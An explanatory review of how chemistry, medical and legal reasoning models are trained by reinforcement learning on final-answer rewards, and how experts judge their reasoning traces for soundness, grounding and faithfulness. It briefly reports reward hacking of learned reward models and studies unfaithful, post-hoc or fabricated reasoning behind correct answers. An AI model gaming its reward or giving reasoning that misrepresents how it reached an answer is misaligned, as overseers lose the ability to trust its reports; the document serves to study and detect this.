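# Expert Review of Reasoning Traces from Domain Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

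## How domain reasoning models are trained and what the reward scores

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Research groups have built such models for medicine, chemistry and law, often with a training method that scores only the final answer, but they still invite physicians, chemists and lawyers to read the reasoning. A model can reach a correct answer even when its reasoning contains errors. In one case, Chem-R, a chemistry model, produced exactly the right structure from a written description of a molecule, but its reasoning described nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its worked example of an error that checking the answer cannot catch.

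### The models and their traces

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces the reasoning and the answer as one continuous string. The reasoning trace is the part of that string between the question and the final answer. Developers usually train the model to put markers around the trace and the answer, so that software can extract and check the answer alone.

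General reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, can be asked clinical or legal questions, but their developers did not build them for that work. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), for example, describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic. Domain models have had further training on the tasks of one profession or science. This section uses four of them as examples.

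- ether0, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and answers questions about molecules and reactions. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained it on 640,730 problems.
- Chem-R, the model of the nitrogen case, has 8 billion parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, set out to make it reason through chemical tasks in the steps a chemist would take.
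- TrustMed-RL, also with 8 billion parameters, conducts a simulated consultation. It typically makes 20 to 30 decisions about questions, examinations and tests before it names a disease, as Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, describe.
- Unilaw-R1 has 7 billion parameters and answers questions from Chinese legal examinations. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, started from a general model of the Qwen family.

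*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in 28 disciplines, reports that small specialised models of this sort often outperform much larger general ones in their own domains. The distinction between specialised and general models also matters for expert review. If a physician finds bad reasoning in a DeepSeek-R1 trace, the physician has learned something about a general model applied to medicine, but little about the effect of rewarding a model for correct diagnoses.

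### Learning from example traces

Training in a domain usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model receives worked examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make the example text more probable, token by token. For all four models above, other language models generated the examples, rather than professionals.

To train ether0, Narayanan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 chemistry problems and had a second model shorten its traces, producing 14,021 demonstrations. They kept traces that ended in a wrong answer, because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many task types and keeping only correct traces would have left little data. At this stage, they wanted only a model that reasons at some length and then writes a legible structure. Cai and colleagues also drew on DeepSeek-R1 to train Unilaw-R1. Both domain models therefore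 learned to write traces by imitating a general model, which blurs the distinction between the two types.

Chem-R was fine-tuned first on plain question-and-answer pairs and then on reasoning traces. To produce the traces, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model a step-by-step protocol for each type of task, the correct answer, and the molecule's functional groups (small clusters of atoms, such as an alcohol or an amide, that largely determine how a molecule behaves), and asked it to write the reasoning. They then deleted the answer, had the model produce it again from the reasoning alone, and kept only the traces for which this worked. This filter shows that a reader can recover the answer from the trace, but not that every statement in the trace is true. Cai and colleagues produced part of Unilaw-R1's training material in a similar way. For a tenth of the responses in which DeepSeek-R1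 had missed the official answer, they gave the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked only for an explanation. Because the models that wrote this material already had the answers, Chem-R and Unilaw-R1 may pick up some of the habit of arguing towards a known result before any reward is applied.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The model writes responses and receives a score for each. In the older form of this training, the score came from a reward model, a second network that had learned to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks the outcome. For a sum, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one. The score is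 typically 1 or 0.

DeepSeek-AI prefers such rules because it found that, in large training runs, models learn to exploit a learned reward model, getting high scores without doing the task any better, a problem known as reward hacking.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed as a cheaper alternative to earlier methods. A single step runs as follows. The training program takes one question and lets the model answer it several times. Because it draws the tokens at random, the responses differ. DeepSeek-R1's developers sampled 16 responses per question, those of TrustMed-RL nine. A checker gives each response i a reward r_i, and the program converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than its siblings:

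A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation (std) are calculated from the rewards in the group. Suppose the model gives eight responses, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then changes the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One limits the effect of any large shift in a token's probability within an update, and the other penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

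When the reward depends on the outcome alone, *DeepSeekMath* sets the advantage of every token in a response to the same normalised reward. If a correct response consists of 800 tokens of reasoning and 20 tokens of answer, all 820 receive +1.73. A sentence in the reasoning about nonexistent nitrogen atoms is therefore reinforced as strongly as the correct structure at the end. Training makes such a sentence less likely only to the extent that it appears more often in responses that fail.

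Under this formula, if all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, apart from the pull of the drift penalty. Narayanan and colleagues report that such groups could make up as much as 90% of a batch, and they kept a store of questions with recently mixed results to work around the waste. A question that the model always answers correctly therefore provides no reward signal for improving its reasoning, however poor that reasoning may be.

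Most current systems of this kind use GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), and researchers have since proposed many variants. TrustMed-RL uses a variant that compares whole consultations and also compares individual decisions the model made at similar stages of different consultations on the same case. The second comparison matters when a single diagnosis comes after two dozen steps.

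### What goes into the score

For ether0, Narayanan and colleagues define the reward of a response y as a product:

r(y) = format(y) × accuracy(y)

The format score is 1 if the response has its markers in the right places and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, except in the training of one specialist version, where a molecule with the right formula that failed the other requirements earned 0.5. Neither factor depends on the wording of the trace, so a response with irrelevant reasoning would still earn a reward of 1 if its markers were in place and its answer passed the check.

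Other developers combine the accuracy and format scores differently. DeepSeek-AI adds them with equal weight, so a correctly formatted response with a wrong answer still receives some reward, whereas multiplying the scores would give it none. Wang and colleagues dropped the format score for Chem-R and rewarded accuracy alone. These versions also don't score the content of the reasoning. Li and colleagues state formally that two models that give the same answers receive the same expected reward, whatever their traces contain.

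Some developers also check the traces during training. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, Narayanan and colleagues collected ether0's correct responses, discarded those whose reasoning another language model judged low-quality, and fine-tuned on the rest. When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a score for the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language, because earlier traces had mixed English and Chinese. This score does not measure whether the reasoning is correct.

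TrustMed-RL and Unilaw-R1 depart further from the pure final-answer reward, and it would be wrong to treat their traces as products of it. In TrustMed-RL a correct diagnosis earns full marks only if the model has also gathered the evidence. Where a case includes images, the reward is

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

where d is the credit for the diagnosis, between 0 and 1, and c is the share of the available image records for which the model obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis without any report earns 0.10. With a quarter of the reports it earns 0.55, and with all of them 1. Ordering or viewing an image does not count. The formula rewards what the model did in the consultation, though, and what it then wrote about the reports remains outside the calculation.

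Cai and colleagues come closer to scoring the reasoning itself. Their total reward is 0.9 times accuracy, plus 0.1 times format, plus 0.1 times a score for legal validity. A language model reads the trace and awards 0, 1 or 2 points for validity. Its instructions mention the legal syllogism (rule, facts, conclusion) and proper citation, but the points depend on how far the trace agrees with the standard answer, so a trace can score well by reaching the right conclusion. A correct, well-formatted response earns 1.0 with no validity points and 1.2 with both, while a wrong one can never exceed 0.3. Despite its small weight, validity can affect training as much as accuracy does, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response to a question is correct and half of them earn both validity points, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers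 had been wrong.

### What the checker accepts as an answer

This training requires answers that a program can check, which are easier to find in some professions than in others. Examination questions are the simplest case because the answer is an option letter. Unilaw-R1 was trained on such questions, mostly from a public collection of 26,365 multiple-choice questions with four options each, with others added from China's National Judicial Examination. A program could also easily check a criminal charge, which comes from a closed list, but not legal advice or pleadings.

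In medicine, the answer may likewise be an option letter, or it may be the name of a disease. Names are harder to check because one disease can have several names, and two similar names can refer to different diseases. Zhan and colleagues therefore map the model's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis to standard disease catalogues and combine the result with a language model's judgement.

Chemistry has a well-suited notation called SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of ordinary characters, with letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and digits for ring closures. Ethanol is CCO, acetic acid is CC(=O)O and benzene is c1ccccc1. Hydrogen atoms are usually omitted. Nitrogen appears as N or n, so even a layman could have compared the trace with the answer in the opening case. One molecule can have several valid strings (OCC is also ethanol), so software converts them to a standard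 form before comparing them.

What counts as "correct" varies across ether0's tasks. For some, the checker requires the exact molecule. For working out the structure of a natural compound, it accepts any proposal sufficiently similar to the true one. When the task is to make a molecule more soluble, a trained model predicts the solubility, and no one measures it. For properties that no program can compute reliably, such as scent, Narayanan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and experimental data. A verified answer from these models has passed a particular check, and a reviewer who compares the trace with the answer needs to know which check it was.

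### Why professionals read the traces

A reasoning trace can be useful to reviewers even if the reward ignores it. Ferdinan and colleagues describe the trace as one of the main advantages of reasoning models over earlier language models, because it makes a decision easier to audit. They write that experts in clinical settings use traces to check whether the model considered other diagnoses and whether it left out an essential step, such as checking for contraindications before proposing a treatment. DeepSeek-AI gave interpretability as a reason for marking off the reasoning. Li and colleagues note that in drug discovery and synthesis planning, the written rationale may be the main evidence available to a human reviewer. A newly designed molecule has no reference answer to compare it with.

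There is also a legal incentive, at least in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. That document comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the FDA guidance, lists the conditions for this exclusion. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient. A language model has no table of rules to review, so its vendor will probably point to the trace and any documents the model retrieved.

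## What an expert can judge by reading a trace

The FDA's condition that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves depends on their being able to find that basis in the text. With a reasoning trace, they can do so only partly. A physician can check whether the trace's medical content is correct and fits the patient, but this doesn't show whether the trace describes how the model arrived at its answer. A reader who has confirmed the medical content may easily believe that it does.

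### Four properties

One clinical case is enough to show how the properties differ. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a sample question. A 47-year-old man with treated hypertension develops sudden shortness of breath and severe chest pain. He has a diastolic murmur (a sound while the heart refills, which can mean a leaking valve), weak femoral pulses in both legs, and signs of a thickened left ventricle on his electrocardiogram. The findings point to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

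A trace is sound if each step is true by the standards of the field and the steps support the answer. For example, the step "A tear that reaches the aortic valve can make it leak" is true and supports a diagnosis of aortic dissection. A trace that contains the false step "A thickened ventricle is a sign of a fresh heart attack" is unsound even if it ends with the right diagnosis.

A trace is grounded if its statements about the patient, molecule or statute match the material they describe. Suppose the trace cites a widened mediastinum on the chest X-ray, but the case description contains no X-ray. The statement is a fabrication, meaning that nothing in the question, the answer or the reference supports it. A physician may still read past it because dissection often produces that finding. Chem-R's nitrogen atoms were also a grounding error. A reviewer needs knowledge of the field to check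 soundness, but can check grounding mostly by looking back at the question.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the other two terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They were writing about older kinds of explanation, such as heat maps that highlight the words behind a prediction, but the definitions apply unchanged to traces. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but is inaccurate about the model may be the worst case. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than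 the full computation leaves something out.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model settles on dissection as its answer because the question resembles one in its training data, and then writes a textbook argument for it. The argument is sound, grounded and plausible, but it is a post-hoc rationale because it isn't how the model reached the answer.

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) describes a system in which a classifier assigned diagnoses from patients' complaints. GPT-3.5, a separate general model, then received the complaints and the diagnosis and had to explain why they matched. It had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanations could not report them. In cases where all three of the study's doctors accepted the diagnosis, each doctor judged between 76% and 98% of the explanations to be free of errors. The result shows that physicians will approve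 explanations that don't reflect how a diagnosis was reached. A reasoning model's traces may still be faithful, because the model writes its trace before its answer, and the trace may well influence the answer.

A false step may also have no effect on the answer. If the trace contains the mistaken sentence about the thickened ventricle, but the model would have named dissection without it, the trace is unsound. If the trace also presents that sentence as a reason, it is unfaithful at that point too. The reader can see that the sentence is false, but not that it had no effect on the answer. Traces also contain guesses that the model later rejects. A rejected guess is not part of the argument for the answer, so a reviewer should record it separately from a false statement that is left uncorrected.

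Conversely, a reader may find a trace that takes a correct shortcut less plausible than a long trace, for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, the whole trace might be a single inference from sudden severe pain, a leaking aortic valve and weak leg pulses to aortic dissection. An experienced cardiologist might reason in much the same way. The trace is sound because everything in it is true and supports the answer, though a teacher would want to see heart attack and pulmonary embolism ruled out.

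Omissions are harder to classify. If the trace leaves out the weak femoral pulses and concludes that the man has had a heart attack, every sentence about the patient may be true, yet the steps no longer support the answer once the missing finding is considered. An omission therefore makes the trace less sound when the missing fact would overturn or seriously weaken the conclusion. Otherwise the trace is only incomplete. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a preprint review of scoring methods, recommends separate scores for completeness and correctness. It describes a test with five clinician-written scenarios in which models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. A reviewer who looks only for false sentences would miss such failures.

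### Why reading cannot establish faithfulness

An expert cannot judge from a trace alone whether it determined the model's answer. Two models could write the same trace and give the same answer, even if the trace determined the answer in one model and the answer came first in the other. A reader would have to judge both traces the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, and that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility.

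An explanation can help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction.

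In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can recognise which sentences in a trace influenced later ones, an ability a reader would need to judge faithfulness. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for school arithmetic problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, and the participant had to pick the one whose removal changed the target. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

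In one question about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave this distance made no difference, whereas deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The problem also stated the distance, so the model could still find it. This is a limit of the method, since deleting one sentence can't show whether the model uses information that is also available elsewhere. The participants were also not domain experts, and a chemist reading about chemistry might do better. But educated adults can solve these problems easily, so the participants probably didn't fail because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

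An expert can find evidence against a trace's faithfulness by reading it. If the trace argues for one molecule and the model answers with another, at least part of the argument did not determine the answer. To show that a trace did produce the answer, researchers need a perturbation test, in which they change the trace or the question and observe whether the answer changes.

### Right and wrong answers

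Soundness and correctness can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The steps are true and support the correct answer | The answer passes the check despite false or irrelevant steps, as with Chem-R's nitrogen atoms |
| Wrong answer | The evidence supported a reasonable conclusion that turned out wrong, or the answer key is at fault | False or contradictory steps end in an error |

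In medicine, sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer because findings make a diagnosis likely without proving it. This should rarely happen when the steps prove the answer, as when a chemist counts the atoms in a formula.

Final-answer rewards cannot penalise unsound reasoning that leads to a right answer, and reviewing only wrong answers misses it. Bajwa and colleagues, for example, gave 162 clinical scenarios to DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both general models, with and without answer options. Without options, R1 was right in 131 cases and Gemini in 144. The researchers sorted the 49 wrong answers by type of error, such as contradictory reasoning, circular logic or a missing alternative diagnosis. They judged 17 of Gemini's 18 wrong answers to be clinically reasonable, though different from the answer key. For the 275 right answers, they counted reasoning steps and references and noted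 unrelated references, but they did not check whether the steps were true.

A peer reviewer of an earlier version, which covered only R1, asked whether the model's correct diagnoses also had correct reasoning. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) replied in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* that, within the scope of the study, they could not assess reasoning steps beyond determining accuracy.

As models improve, an expert who reads only the traces behind wrong answers misses a larger share of the unsound ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and that 10% of the traces behind right answers and 60% of those behind wrong answers are unsound. That makes nine unsound traces with right answers and six with wrong ones, so the expert would miss nine of the 15.

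### Rubrics, step labels and comparisons

Most expert reviews use a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a scale for each. Medical educators developed several of these rubrics for human learners. Revised-IDEA, which they use for admission notes, covers the summary of the case, the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings), the explanation of the choice, and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues note that its reliability on model output has not yet been established. They also note that reviewers who use such rubrics assume the writer meaningfully describes his or her own reasoning, an assumption that needs testing for a language model.

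Educators have run into this limit with students too. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* describes how the team building a rubric for a practical examination removed the items on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) because a written patient note could not represent it.

CLEVER was designed for diagnosis by language models. It belongs to the work on MedFound, a medical model with 176 billion parameters that *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) introduced, and its eight measures include diagnostic reasoning and risk management. (A different framework with the same acronym, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, has experts rate such things as medical summaries and answers about clinical notes.)

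*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on CLEVER and Revised-IDEA to assess a system in which several instances of a model act as specialists and change details of the case to test each diagnosis. Two physicians, both co-authors, compared its traces with those from an ordinary step-by-step prompt in 12 pairs, half with correct diagnoses and half with wrong ones. They answered yes or no to questions about factual errors, hallucinations, potential harm and completeness, and rated qualities such as coherence from 1 to 5. In nine of their 24 ratings of the new system's traces (37.5%), they reported factual errors. This figure combines correct and wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis was unsound.

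The same physicians also had more confidence in the new system's trace in 66.7% of paired comparisons, which is a judgement of plausibility. Paired comparisons help decide which of two systems writes better traces, but both traces in a pair may contain false statements, even if the preferred one contains fewer.

Step-by-step labels come closer to the definition of soundness. The reviewer divides the trace into steps and marks each as true or false. The reported accuracy depends heavily on whether one counts correct steps or error-free traces. If 98% of steps are correct and errors occur independently, only about 82% of ten-step traces are free of error (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), and a developer can truthfully report either figure. The labels also don't show whether the true steps support the conclusion or whether an essential step is missing, so the reviewer has to judge both for the trace as a whole.

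### Language models as substitute judges

Expert review is slow, and researchers often ask another language model to do it. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined how well this works. Their collection, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians wrote the reasoning steps for each, and a third decided where they disagreed. The score for a model's explanation is

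R = (expert steps present in the explanation) / (expert steps required)

When the judge model was given the experts' steps, its scores correlated with human experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model under review, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 without them. The unaided judge's scores were also far too high, averaging between 0.82 and 0.91 for the twelve models, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A judge model that sees only the question and the explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a physician, at least when the judge is GPT-4o-mini, the small general model that Zhou and colleagues used.

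An assessment by the aided judge took about five hours on average, compared with 62 for the experts. Both were checking whether the listed steps were present, so the high correlation shows only that a model can apply the physicians' checklist much as they do. The score is closer to a measure of completeness than of soundness. The formula subtracts nothing for false additions, so an explanation with all three expected steps and an invented X-ray would score 3 out of 3, while a correct shortcut with one of the three steps would score 1.

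This also affects how to interpret the study's comparison of OpenAI's o3 with MedGemma-27B, a medical model. o3 had the highest answer accuracy, 69%, but scored lower on reasoning than MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy alone does not adequately measure medical reasoning. They mention a correct answer that followed from flawed reasoning, but a model that writes brief explanations would also lose points under this formula even if it made no errors.

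Scores also depend on the judge model. For the same set of explanations, larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones gave between 0.70 and 0.89, so a developer could get a better result simply by choosing a weak judge.

### How far experts agree

The human experts who set the standard for these judges often disagree with one another. The study by Umerenkov and colleagues is dated as a test of GPT-3.5, but its figures on disagreement are still useful. In the first stage, GPT-3.5 explained why patients' complaints fitted diagnoses taken from physicians' records. Three doctors, with nine to 40 years of experience, reviewed the results. All three accepted the diagnosis in 388 cases. At least two of them found an error in the explanation in 20 of these cases (5%), and at least one did in 115 (30%).

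The two percentages describe the same explanations. The first doctor faulted 77 of them, the second 26 and the third 35, which means all three objected to the same explanation only three or four times. If each doctor had picked that number of explanations at random, about 124 would have drawn an objection from at least one doctor and 13 or 14 from a majority. The actual figures are close to these.

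Researchers usually express agreement beyond chance as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On average, two doctors gave the same verdict on about 81% of the explanations. Because they passed most of the explanations, they would have agreed on about 79% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore below 0.1. Raw agreement can also mislead with model judges. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 such judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

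According to Umerenkov and colleagues, many of the objections raised by only one doctor were valid concerns that the other two had missed, and they suspect that the true error rate lies between 5% and 30%. One of the researchers, who had medical training, also reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had faulted and found invented symptoms in 24 of them, while the doctors' comments had mentioned invented symptoms in 12. Anyone can detect these failures of grounding by comparing the explanation with the patient's complaints, yet experienced physicians overlooked half of them. A majority vote discards valid objections that only one reviewer noticed, so a review should report lone objections as well as the majority's.

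Agreement can be much better when the task is narrow. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, two specialists in oral medicine rated the reasoning of general models about four classes of blistering disease, and their agreement before discussion was "substantial". For clinical notes by human learners, Jiang and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 for Revised-IDEA, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the original IDEA. A reliability of 1 would mean that raters' scores coincide. Clear criteria and a familiar type of text probably explain part of the difference.

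### How many traces a review needs

Experts' time is expensive, so samples are often small. Suppose reviewers read n traces and find no flaw. If the true share of flawed traces is p, and the traces are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the p for which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers find nothing wrong in 15 traces, the limit is 18%, so they cannot rule out that nearly one in five traces is flawed. The limit falls to 4% with 75 clean traces and to 1% with 299. To estimate how often right answers rest on unsound reasoning, reviewers can use only the traces with right answers. You et al. had six such traces for each method, so even if all six had been flawless, the true rate could have been as high as 39%.

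The number of verdicts or traces can overstate the number of independent observations. Five reviewers who read the same 15 traces produce 75 verdicts, but the sample is still 15 traces. Five responses to each of 15 questions are better, but a model that misunderstands a question will often do so every time. If the correlation between responses to the same question is 0.5, these 75 traces carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and the limit rises from 4% to 11%.

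The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every flaw. If they catch only half of the flawed traces, the limit doubles, to about 8% for 75 independent traces and 36% for 15. The disagreement among the three doctors suggests that this correction is often necessary.

### Knowing the right answer

Reviewers of benchmark questions usually know the correct answer, and this may change how they read. A physician who knows that the man has a dissection may fill in a missing step without noticing, or forgive a weak argument because it leads to the correct diagnosis. The same weakness in a trace that ends with a diagnosis of heart attack would look like the cause of the error. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a related problem in tests of faithfulness, where correct labels bias the evaluation towards what people think the model should have done.

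The evidence on hindsight in these reviews is indirect. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, the doctors looked for errors in an explanation only after they had accepted the diagnosis, so there is no comparison with explanations of diagnoses they rejected. Each doctor accepted more diagnoses with an explanation than without one (426 against 399 for the first, 397 against 378 for the second, and 455 against 414 for the third). The influence may well also run the other way, so that doctors who have accepted a diagnosis find its explanation more convincing.

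Reviewers who don't know the reference answer may miss omissions and subtle errors. A sensible compromise is to have them read each trace twice. On the first reading, they mark false and ungrounded statements without the reference answer, in a set that mixes right and wrong results so that they can't assume either. Then they receive the reference answer and look for what is missing. If they record a verdict after each reading, the difference shows how much the answer changed their judgement, whether by helping them find real gaps or by making them more lenient.

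## What clinicians found

In one review, clinicians judged nearly 68% of the reasoning behind a set of mostly correct diagnoses to be wrong, but that review covered general models and explanations for only ten patients. Reviews of models trained for medicine were more favourable, though the reviews differ so much in design that medical training may not be the reason.

### Rheumatoid arthritis

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested how well six general models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. None of the models had further training on medical tasks. The data came from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. Medical professionals had filled in a form about each patient's symptoms and painful joints, and a doctor had recorded the diagnosis. The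 models had to answer either "Rheumatoid Arthritis" or "Not Rheumatoid Arthritis". The researchers ran each model alone, with access to earlier patients' records, and in chains of two or three prompts in which the later prompts reviewed the earlier response.

The best combination of model and arrangement was right for about 95% of the 60 test patients. This is less impressive because 85% of the patients in the full dataset had the disease, so a program that always answered yes would have been right for 85% of them. Some combinations scored below 85%, including GPT-4o in the two-prompt arrangement, which scored 76%.

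To review the reasoning, Maharana and colleagues randomly chose five patients with the disease and five without it. Specialists rated each explanation as correct, as having a minor flaw (partly accurate but with several errors) or as having a major flaw (entirely unsound). The paper does not give the number of specialists. The researchers report results for two of the models in all four arrangements. Each number in the table is out of ten patients.

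| Arrangement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: right diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct explanations | GPT-4o: right diagnoses | GPT-4o: correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| With earlier records | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Two prompts, with records | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Three prompts, with records | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

In the row for a single prompt with earlier records, both models diagnosed all ten patients correctly, so each model's six flawed explanations came with correct diagnoses. Four of Gemini's six had major flaws and two had minor ones. The other rows don't show which explanations belonged to correct diagnoses, although Gemini alone must have had at least eight correct diagnoses without a correct explanation.

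Maharana and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 68%, and they describe it as a share of "reasoning tokens" in one place and of explanations in another. In the table, 56 of the 80 explanations (70%) were not fully correct, so the published figure probably counts minor flaws as wrong reasoning. If minor flaws are acceptable, 21 of Gemini's 40 explanations pass. All 80 explanations concern the same ten patients, so a few difficult cases could have affected the result considerably.

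The explanations may not have been reasoning traces. When the researchers prompted the model for a diagnosis, they instructed it to write only the diagnosis. The paper's appendix contains a separate prompt that gives the model the patient's details and a diagnosis, with instructions to list reasons for and against it. The printed sample explanations follow this prompt's layout. If the researchers produced all the explanations this way, the specialists were reading post-hoc rationales, like the GPT-3.5 explanations that Umerenkov and colleagues had doctors review.

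The specialists rated one of these samples, about a 45-year-old woman with pain in her right wrist and hand, as having a major flaw. Gemini's explanation cites "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis" as evidence. The only such diagnosis in her record is the doctor's final one, so the model presumably used the conclusion it had to explain as evidence for that conclusion. The explanation also treats the fact that her pain increased with activity and eased with rest as a sign of the disease, although the prompt had listed the opposite pattern as typical.

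*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, tested newer general models on 50 new cases. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, QwQ and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Two rheumatologists in training and one consultant independently rated the models' reasons on a four-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 36 correct justifications out of 50 and DeepSeek R1 had 28, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10 and QwQ had 6.

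DeepSeek R1 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 82%, when it could consult earlier records. Because 84% of the patients in the dataset had the disease, diagnosing it in every patient would probably have been about as accurate. The conference abstract doesn't state which setup produced the rated justifications. If DeepSeek's came from its most accurate setup, in which it diagnosed 41 patients correctly, at least 13 of those diagnoses lacked a correct justification.

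Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested in both studies, and its share of correct explanations rose from 25% in the first to 72% in the second. The studies covered the same disease and came from the same research group, but they used different patients and different rating scales. The 68% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often general models reason wrongly about rheumatoid arthritis, let alone about medicine. The two studies do show that specialists can reject many of a model's reasons even when its diagnoses are mostly right.

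### Wrong answers to examination questions

Other reviewers looked for the causes of wrong answers. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek R1, again a general model, 100 randomly selected questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. R1 answered 93 correctly. One author, a practising medical professional, analysed the reasoning traces for the seven wrong answers. R1 writes these traces before it answers, without being asked for an explanation.

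In four of these cases the model recognised the patient's condition but chose the wrong next step:

- For a leg whose blood supply a clot had cut off, it went straight to surgery and skipped the heparin infusion that should come first.
- For porphyria cutanea tarda, a disorder that makes skin blister in sunlight, it chose hydroxychloroquine over the removal of blood, largely because the patient's iron stores were normal.
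- For a premature baby with a blood vessel near the heart that had failed to close, it chose surgery because it overestimated how far the baby's age ruled out drug treatment.
- For a woman whose cholesterol drug, niacin, caused flushing, it changed the drug when it should have treated the flushing.

Most steps in such a trace can be sound, so a score based on the share of correct steps would be high. The error is in the last clinical judgement, on which the patient's treatment depends.

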